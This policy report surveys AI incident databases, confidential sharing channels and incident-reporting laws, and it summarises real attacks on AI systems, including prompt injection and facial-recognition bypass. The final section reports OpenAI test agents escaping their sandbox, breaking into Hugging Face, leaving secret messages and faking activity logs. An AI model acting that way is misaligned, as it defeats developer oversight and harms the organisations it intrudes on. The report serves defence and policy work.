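The two incident totals differ partly because of scale and partly because the databases define incidents differently. A scam that a bank employee stops would be an incident in the AIID but, at most, a hazard in the OECD monitor. The OECD gives its daily intake as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another, and does not explain the difference. It does not verify the accuracy of the news reports and warns that entries may contain errors and omissions.

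*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of news about AI risks, measures the error rates of its own automated sorting, which is a different system from the OECD's. About 90% of the reports its classifier accepted did describe AI risk events, but it missed about 24% of the reports it should have accepted. Its developers preferred missing some events to including irrelevant ones.

Merging records involves a similar trade-off. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined records from the AIID, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automation. The researchers told a language model to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident, while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. The combined dataset has 1,901 incidents, far fewer than the OECD monitor alone lists. Duplicates probably explain some of the difference, but the researchers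 also removed OECD events that involved no actual harm or no real role for AI. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a narrower use of automation, matching each newly submitted AIID report to an existing incident.

### How much of the material concerns security

Neither database clearly separates security incidents from other incidents. Atherton and McGregor treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways to look at an incident, so one entry can fall under all three. The AIID has optional fields for details such as the attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors and outside contributors fill them in inconsistently. To find security incidents, researchers therefore have to search by keyword and read the results.

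The five newest entries on the home page in September are a tiny sample, but they suggest that security incidents are a minority. They were the transcription error, two cases of American police officers using licence-plate readers to track women they knew, the case of a man accused of making sexual deepfakes of a former neighbour, and a knife attack that the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT. Nobody defeated or tricked an AI model in any of them.

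The AIID also excludes many attacks that matter to people who run AI systems, because it only covers harm that an AI component helped to cause. If a company's AI programme leaks employee data because of ordinary faulty access controls, Atherton and McGregor consider the case out of scope. ShadowRay might also be out of scope, since no AI model helped to cause the harm. This boundary is sensible for a database about harm from AI, but security teams have to protect the servers as well as the model.

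In a 2024 CEUR workshop paper, *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen tried to find out how often attackers had exploited weaknesses in AI itself. In November 2023 they searched six databases: the AIID, AIAAIC, AVID, a map called Where in the World is AI?, CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents. To qualify, a case needed a reliable report of a real event in which somebody had deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm.

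The researchers searched the AIID and AIAAIC for words that suggest an attack, such as "exploit" and "hack", and the two cybersecurity databases for words that suggest AI, such as "model" and "prompt". They also considered every entry in AVID, and every case on the map except those its makers had marked as helpful. They then reviewed all the candidates by hand.

Only six incidents met all four criteria:

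- Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce hate speech.
- People made small changes to posts containing COVID-19 disinformation so that Facebook's filters would miss them.
- Twitter users took over a bot called remoteli.io through prompt injection.
- Uploaders got a suicide video past TikTok's moderation by posting many different versions.
- Fraudsters hijacked a camera feed to get past facial recognition in a Chinese local government's tax system, and obtained $77 million through false invoices.
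- Attackers replaced a component used by PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, with a malicious program.

The last case is a doubtful fit, and a stricter count would leave it out and reach five. Tuovinen and Halunen excluded conventional weaknesses in AI systems, and swapping one software package for another is a conventional attack, even if the victims work on AI.

Another 27 incidents met three criteria fully and the fourth in part. Most were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. Eight more may have been relevant but had too little detail to judge, sometimes because the database linked only to a paywalled article. None of the incidents in any of these groups came from CISA's catalogue or EuRepoC.

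Tuovinen and Halunen thought that the real-world impact was probably still small, but they gave four possible reasons for finding so few attacks: attackers might seldom exploit weaknesses in AI, victims might conceal attacks to protect their reputations, reports might exist in places they did not search, and their keywords might have missed relevant entries. They assumed that all four played some part. They also warned that self-driving cars appeared often in the results because researchers and journalists pay them so much attention, so their frequency is weak evidence of how vulnerable they are.

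The result from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence because the catalogue's entry conditions tend to exclude attacks on model behaviour. CISA has since added flaws in AI software, but they are conventional and would not meet the fourth criterion.

Later work gives larger numbers but does not settle the question. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that documented 89 real-world attack scenarios from MITRE ATLAS and the AIID, but they do not say how many caused harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's material into 14 themes, including cyberattacks. However, it measures each theme's share of media coverage, which can rise without any increase in attacks.

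In a press release, the security company PointGuard AI (2026) announced a tracker with nearly 80 "AI-related security incidents" from 2025 and 2026. The company says the tracker covers both documented incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities, so some entries may be weaknesses that nobody has exploited. It also claims that more than half occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, although it published the release on 18 February, the 49th day of the year.

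The count of six is out of date, because the AIID had about 650 incidents at the time of the search and has more than doubled in size since. But none of the newer figures was compiled using the same four criteria, so they don't show whether harmful attacks on AI components have become a larger share of the incidents reported in the press.

### What defenders can use

Press-based records lack most of what a security team needs to detect an attack. The AIID's core fields have no place for a file hash, a network address or a software version. The deployer field can hold either the company that ran a system or the attacker who used it, and a reader can't tell which from the field alone. A 500-character description has little room for the order of events in an attack, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out technical claims that the sources do not establish.

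Tuovinen and Halunen's summary of the tax fraud case gives the target, the general method and the amount stolen. It omits which devices and software versions the fraudsters used, how they fed false images into the camera, and what traces this left in the logs. Without those details, someone who runs a similar facial recognition system knows that the attack is possible but not how to search for it. Even a product's name can mislead because, as Atherton and McGregor warn, a system may change substantially over the years while keeping the same brand.

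*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered, whereas developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data about incidents in their own systems. Journalists also choose stories for their readers. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that pursue hidden aims, argues that news-based collections favour novel or emotional stories and cases with serious measurable harm, and are likely to miss technical incidents that cause no deaths.

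These databases can also be slow. One of the licence-plate cases on the AIID's home page in September 2026 is based on a local television report from October 2022. That delay hardly matters to a historian of police misconduct, but an attacker's network address would be useless after four years.

Some entries lead to better evidence. Atherton and McGregor prefer primary documents, such as regulators' notices and company disclosures, when these are public and readable, and encourage editors to link to technical postmortems. In such cases, a defender can use the AIID as an index and follow the link to the details.

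The records are more useful for deciding what to protect and test. Tuovinen and Halunen found recurring patterns when they included the partially and possibly relevant cases: people fooled face and voice recognition, got material past spam filters and content moderation, bypassed chatbots' restrictions, and took control of robots and vehicles. Some methods were very simple. A flat photograph could fool basic facial recognition, and identical twins had reportedly fooled both face and voice systems. The reports about twins are enough reason for a bank that plans to let customers log in by voice to add a test with siblings. The $77 million loss in the tax case may also help its security staff justify the cost.

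A defender can search the AIID for a type of system, such as chatbots or AI coding assistants, and read what has gone wrong with it elsewhere. The number of entries is a poor way to rank suppliers, because a company may have a high count only because it sells many products or editors have tagged it more thoroughly.

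## Confidential reporting between organisations

A victim's own files contain much of what press-based databases lack, such as the order of events in an attack and the traces it left. The victim can share these details with other defenders without publishing them, for example through an ISAC or a government agency. In the United States, several organisations have set up or proposed such channels for AI. The value of these channels depends on what companies are willing to send.

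### Why victims stay silent

A company that reports an attack takes a risk, mostly for the benefit of others. Its account of how the attacker got in could help a customer sue it for careless security or give a regulator grounds for a fine. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, multiple experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the experts saw uncertainty about liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

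Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, is another worry. Suppose three rival banks meet to discuss an attack that came through a chatbot supplier, and all three then drop the supplier. Each may have had a good reason, but the supplier could claim that they had agreed to boycott it.

A report can also expose the company's customers. Nearly all the practitioners Vasan and colleagues questioned named the exposure of private information as a difficulty in sharing. AI systems probably make this problem worse, because an analyst needs the prompts and conversation logs to reconstruct a prompt injection, and these can contain anything customers typed or uploaded.

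Fear of bad publicity is harder to document, because a company that hides an attack for this reason is unlikely to say so. The 2026 cases in which AI agents under test broke into real organisations give some indication of it. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The companies may have needed some of that time to notice and investigate the incidents.

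McGregor points out that a record that helps engineers make a product safer can also help an injured customer win a product-liability claim. He considers security information commercially easier to share. One likely reason is that a security report describes an outside attacker, so the company appears as a victim.

The agent break-ins are hard to place in this distinction because each was both an attack on the organisation the agent broke into and a malfunction of the developer's product. The records that best explain the malfunction are also the ones a claimant's lawyer would most want.

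Legal protection can reduce these risks, but it doesn't give anyone a positive reason to report. Sean Cairncross, as US National Cyber Director, argued in October 2025 that companies would share more if they saw the government act on what they sent, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). He thought this would be a stronger incentive than legal protection, which he also wanted Congress to renew.

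### MITRE's AI Incident Sharing

MITRE opened a confidential channel called AI Incident Sharing in September 2024. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, describe it as a community of trusted contributors who both supply and receive information. A report goes through five steps:

1. An organisation fills in a form on the project's website. Colter and colleagues think other defenders benefit most from details of the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the organisation detected the incident. The form is based on STIX, so software can process the answers.
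2. A data-sharing agreement governs what MITRE and the members may do with the report. The launch announcement does not set out its terms.
3. MITRE keeps the report in a protected database, separate from the public ATLAS catalogue.
4. MITRE removes the details that would identify the victim and keeps the technical ones.
5. Trusted members receive the anonymised version.

The fourth step is the hardest to do well. If only two hospital groups use a certain diagnostic model, a report that names the model narrows the possible victims to those two. MITRE could describe it more vaguely as "a medical imaging system", but then the other hospital group might not realise that the warning applies to its own software. More reports would make this easier, since MITRE could combine similar cases into one warning.

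Colter and colleagues compare the channel to two other programmes that MITRE operates, CVE and ASIAS. American airlines and other aviation bodies use ASIAS to pool safety data. ASIAS is the closer comparison because airlines contribute on the understanding that their data will stay confidential, whereas CVE exists to publish vulnerabilities.

It is unclear how much organisations use AI Incident Sharing. Neither the launch announcement nor *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025), which sets out MITRE's plans for 2025, gives the number of submissions. Without a count, a company can't easily tell whether membership would bring it regular warnings or almost none. The plans list faster incident sharing as an aim, covering both attacks on AI systems and failures of them.

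The project's partners at launch included Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the security firm CrowdStrike, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and FS-ISAC, the financial sector's ISAC. These are mostly organisations that use or defend AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not listed, although a developer can often see attacks on its models that no single customer would notice.

MITRE also publishes case studies in ATLAS. The one on ShadowRay, which it released with the new channel, shows why a victim's own account would be useful. Oligo Security estimated that attackers might have compromised machines and computing power worth almost $1 billion. Colter and colleagues' summary instead gives that figure as what users paid for hijacked machines and computing time. A few victims could have corrected this by sharing their cloud bills in confidence.

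### Reporting to CISA under the AI playbook

Companies can also report to the government. CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which it works with companies and other governments on cyber defence. In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how JCDC partners should share information about AI. About 150 AI specialists contributed to it, according to ExecutiveGov.

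In the earlier example, a company's AI assistant followed instructions hidden in an email and forwarded customer records. The company's security team can report the incident to the JCDC by email. The playbook's checklist covers a description of the incident or vulnerability, how the company detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected. According to GovFresh's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, CISA then analyses the information and passes it to relevant partners. Those partners might learn what the hostile email looked like before they received one themselves.

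CISA wants partners to share information "early and often", because AI systems are complex and the root cause of a security problem can be hard to find. Early reports help other defenders, but they may worry the reporting company's lawyers because they may contain guesses that turn out to be wrong, including guesses about the company's own mistakes.

Reporting under the playbook is voluntary and does not replace legally required notices. CISA limits the playbook to security, leaving out AI safety, fairness and ethics. If the assistant had forwarded the records because it misunderstood a request, with no hostile email involved, the playbook might not apply.

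### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main legal protection for companies that share threat information in the United States is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It has the same initials as the agency CISA but is separate from it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes how the Act works. Companies may share information about identifying and defending against cyber threats with each other and with the federal government. They must remove personal information first. In return, they get several kinds of protection:

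- They do not face antitrust liability for sharing that the Act authorises.
- Federal and state disclosure laws do not apply to the shared information, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain it through a public-records request.
- Regulators can't use the information against the company in regulatory proceedings, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank.
- A company that shares through designated channels of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is also protected from lawsuits over the act of sharing.

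If the company in the example tells CISA about the hostile email, the last protection prevents a customer from suing it for doing so. The customer can presumably still sue over the lost records, because the loss came from the attack and not from the report.

Lawfare explains that the Act also requires federal agencies to share threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with companies in good time, and to give classified information to people with the right clearance. One way they share indicators is through Automated Indicator Sharing, a voluntary programme in which DHS sends them directly from its server to participants' servers. Each participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. Most of the indicators come from government agencies, though companies can send theirs too. According to the Congressional Research Service, participants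 can also report manually and still receive the Act's protection, because they have already signed the agreement.

How well the Act covers AI is uncertain, because Congress wrote it before generative AI and it does not specifically address it. The Automated Indicator Sharing programme defines an indicator as a technical artefact or observable sign that an attack is imminent, under way or may already have succeeded. The sender's address in the example clearly fits this definition, and the hidden instructions probably do too. A log showing that the assistant obeys such instructions in one attempt out of ten is harder to classify, because it describes a weakness of the product more than a sign of an attack. McGregor's point about product liability also applies to this kind of record. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts who advised GAO said that the Act's age makes AI-specific threats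 difficult to report.

The Act was still in force in late November 2026, but only through a temporary extension. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The next extension ran until 30 September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that Congress was moving the date to 11 December 2026.

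A longer renewal has majority support in at least one chamber. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives included an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, along with a legal definition of AI. The Senate had not begun debating its own version because a vote to start failed 50 to 46 in July over unrelated matters. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for homeland security, wants any long renewal to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described the standoff in November as more than a year old.

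People disagree about how much the interruptions matter. When the Act first expired, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that the loss of protection might discourage sharing. The Congressional Research Service wrote that exchanges between companies, and the market for some security services, might collapse without the Act's explicit authorisations. No such collapse seems to have happened. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, said in October 2026 that he had not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension, according to Bureaucracy Times.

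Daniel's view is useful evidence, but his alliance consists of security companies, which exchange threat information as part of their business and would probably be among the last to stop. A hospital or small manufacturer that reports an incident once in several years, on its lawyers' advice, may react quite differently to an uncertain law. Nobody has published a comparison of how often such companies reported before, during and after the lapses, and the lapses may have been too short for a comparison to show much.

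Other protections have weakened. The government used to meet infrastructure companies through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, whose rules let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. DHS closed the council and replaced it 15 months later with ANCHOR-CI. The new charter omits the liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that industry leaders had relied on these protections for candid conversations about vulnerabilities.

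On 12 November 2026, the White House's AI task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reported. It also discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. Geller (2026) pointed out in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force earlier that month. Its absence is odd because the playbook directs reports to CISA.

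### The planned AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first ISAC to focus on a technology instead of a sector, and that AI companies would probably use it to exchange threat information and brief the government. Federal agencies could then, for example, warn hospitals or power companies about a newly found weakness in a model they use.

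The center did not yet exist in February 2026. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a "pre-decisional memo" containing several options was moving through the government. He knew of no launch date. Officials were still discussing how to divide leadership between government and industry, and how to avoid duplicating the work of private groups. No later launch announcement has been found.

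Soon after the plan appeared, the IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, argued against creating a new body. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes AI as one of many tools that attackers use. Nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware, and one of an ISAC's jobs is to look at all threats together so that members can decide which matter most. A water company, for example, has to compare the danger of AI-written phishing emails with that of an unpatched pump controller.

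The IT-ISAC also argued that the government could share any intelligence about AI threats through existing bodies immediately, without waiting for a new one. The IT-ISAC already discussed AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, and ISACs exchanged information through a national council. More than half a year later, the planned center still existed only as a draft memo, which strengthens that argument. However, the IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and attention.

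Its comparison with phishing is convincing for attacks that people carry out with AI, because an AI-written email targets an ordinary employee in an ordinary sector. It is weaker for attacks on AI systems themselves. Poisoned training data or a method for extracting a model's weights concerns the few companies that train large models and everyone who uses those models, in every sector. If a hospital and a bank found the same fault in a model, the hospital would tell Health-ISAC and the bank would tell FS-ISAC. Somebody would then have to notice that the two reports describe one problem and contact the developer. The national council could do this, but only if the reports identify the model precisely enough for it to match them.

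Andersen said the government wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that the industry would not feel it needed to create a parallel group, but six months later a large part of the industry proposed one.

### SAFE and Gold Eagle

On 4 August 2026, members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, explained the proposal the same day. It argued that companies tend to investigate AI security incidents internally, so others never learn what went wrong, and that no widely adopted system existed for sharing such failures in confidence.

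Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* summarises the draft principles, under which organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses confidentially and SAFE would notify any affected organisation in good time. Participants would then analyse the case together to learn from it, without assigning blame or enforcing rules. The review would cover the whole system around the model, including its safeguards, connected tools, operators and component suppliers. SAFE might publish the results as reusable tests, detection rules, recommended settings and advice on incident response. The same process would apply to open and proprietary systems.

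Reports of near misses could be SAFE's most useful contribution. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that breaches make headlines, but nobody publishes a case in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it. The AIID's rules would normally exclude such a case as a blocked probe. Yet other companies could learn from it what similar agents may try on their systems and which safeguard stopped this one. A near miss may also be easier to share, because there is no injured party to sue.

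Confidentiality and notification could conflict in the more serious cases. If a developer reports that its agent broke into a supplier's server during a test, the supplier needs to know what the agent touched, but a proper answer would make it fairly obvious whose agent it was. The supplier could then demand compensation. The promise to avoid blame binds at most the participants in SAFE, and the proposal expressly leaves existing legal and contractual obligations in place. A developer might therefore readily report near misses but hesitate to report successful break-ins.

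Under the draft, governance would be independent, with representatives from across the AI industry and related groups, and no single vendor would be able to control the findings. This is sensible for a scheme that came out of an NVIDIA-led alliance, since some reports will concern the products of companies that fund or run it. The 2015 Act's antitrust protection would also be valuable to a group in which many competitors discuss each other's failures. When SAFE was announced in August, it was a proposal open to outside contributions and not yet a working service.

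Gold Eagle, which the US government announced in July 2026, is instead a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find. Models can now discover flaws in large numbers, and US officials worry that attackers will use the same ability against banks, hospitals and energy networks. According to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, the arrangement lets AI developers and providers of essential services share findings, coordinate their responses and avoid duplicating work. It follows a June presidential order that gave the job to the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office. Developers of open-source models also take part, though Cairncross did not name any.

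| | SAFE | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| What participants share | AI security incidents and near misses | Software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found |
| Who started it | Members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance | The White House |
| Who the participants are | Organisations from across the AI industry | AI developers and providers of essential services |
| Intended result | Tests, detection rules and guidance | A coordinated response to each flaw |
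| Stage reached | Proposal, August 2026 | Official launch announcement, July 2026 |

A company has less to lose by sharing a vulnerability than by sharing an incident. A newly found flaw may have no victim yet, and the finder can present it as a success. In an incident report, the company usually admits that some safeguard failed. If both schemes work as planned, Gold Eagle will probably receive far more material than SAFE, but the difference will be weak evidence of whether flaws or incidents are more common.

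Some events would need both kinds of report. For example, an AI agent doing a routine task for a power company might find an unknown flaw in a database program and use it to read files it had no permission to read. The power company could report the flaw through Gold Eagle, and the database's maker could fix it, but the fix would not make the agent less likely to use the next flaw it finds. Other companies that use the agent would need a description of what it did and the circumstances, which SAFE proposes to collect.

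## Incident reports required by law

Laws can make a company report an incident it would prefer to keep quiet. The European Union, California and New York have each passed such a law for developers of advanced AI models. General cybersecurity laws may also require reports from these developers or from the organisations their models harm. The reports go to a government office, so what other defenders learn from them depends largely on what that office is allowed to share.

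California's lawmakers made companies disclose information mainly as evidence for future policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the state's law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes their dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may turn out to be wrong, but delay leaves people exposed to serious risks. The law does much less to help warn the next target of an attack.

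### Duties on AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires two groups of providers to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this category. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened.

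For both duties, Article 3 defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses.

The duty on model providers began on 2 August 2025, although providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. Under an amendment covered in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

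The Act does not define "undue delay" for model providers, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines. OpenAI and other providers have signed the code as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. The code gives signatories two days to make a first report of a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. It lists cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of the company as examples of serious cybersecurity breaches.

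California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The reporting duty applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, but smaller frontier developers must report incidents too. The law calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and recognises four kinds:

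- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

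A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

A thief could therefore copy the weights of a leading model without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that made the bill less strict by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

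A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal for these reports, which members of the public can also use.

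New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident in the same words as California. In New York, however, developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and they must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

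| | EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | EU AI Act: high-risk systems | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The model's provider | The system's provider | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | A serious incident | A serious incident | Any of four critical safety incidents | The same four |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
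| Recipient | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What other defenders see | No right to see reports | No right to see reports | No right to see reports; the state compiles an anonymised yearly summary | No right to see reports; the department may pass them to others |
| Start | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

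### General cybersecurity duties

Three broader laws also deal with incident reporting. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers organisations that provide important services, and its Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will cover operators of critical infrastructure.

| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act | CIRCIA |
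|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Organisations that CISA's final rule will define |
| Trigger | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | A vulnerability in the product that a malicious actor has exploited, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment |
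| Deadline | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72 hours, final report later | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a ransom payment |
| Recipient | National response team or regulator | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | CISA |
| Status | National laws were due by 17 October 2024, and many countries were late | Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 | Reports become compulsory only when a final rule takes effect |

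CISA published its proposed CIRCIA rule in April 2024. It missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

These laws apply whether or not an AI model caused the incident. NIS2 does not list model developers as a sector, but a developer that also runs a cloud service could fall under it. A cloud company could also have to report an attack that hijacks its AI servers, as in ShadowRay, if the disruption or loss is severe enough. NIS2 is broader than the AI laws in one respect, because it includes incidents that "could cause" serious damage, so an organisation may have to report an attack before that damage occurs.

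The Cyber Resilience Act generally applies to products that customers install or connect, and less often to a chatbot that they reach through a website. Its requirement of a "malicious actor" may also exclude some AI incidents. If an AI agent exploits an unknown flaw in a commercial program during a test, without any human intending it, the program's maker could argue that nobody malicious was involved, even though the flaw would be just as dangerous to other users.

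### How the laws apply to the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the case did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A Cal OES spokesperson later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

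As worded, three of the four categories fairly clearly do not apply. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out the categories for weights and loss of control. The definition of catastrophic risk includes both an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, so lawmakers had anticipated this kind of conduct, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the remaining issue, deception, in three parts and finds each uncertain.

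The first requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs looks a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, so the case that this requirement is met is stronger than it was when Snow testified.

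The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so Arnold and Llerena's view that this element is arguably met seems closer to the wording.

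Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part, since the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious. One could answer that agents that evade control and carry out a cyberattack have done two of the things the law associates with catastrophe. Neither argument is decisive, because the law does not define how much extra risk is "material".

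The officials' public explanation does not settle this. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether the portal had received any reports. He replied that the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but OpenAI's case had not met the threshold. She then listed thresholds for model size, spending, injuries and damage, but neither she nor Snow mentioned deception. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the attack, Mission Local reported.

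Arnold and Llerena also object that the test is circular. It often takes a detailed investigation to tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what the event implies about future risk. Under the law, the developer has to report only after it has answered those questions, although the report is supposed to help the government answer them.

New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition would raise the same doubts. Its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that meet that definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he thought his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

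OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI. The EU definition of a serious incident is easier to meet because it has no minimum number of victims or billion-dollar threshold. It also includes indirect results. A break-in might qualify as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if it exposed personal data. The code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks, fits the case most directly.

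OpenAI's notification does not prove that the law required one. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test and at least one of the models was unreleased, so it could have claimed the exemption for that model. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act has no provision on whether a laboratory test counts as real-world testing once the model escapes.

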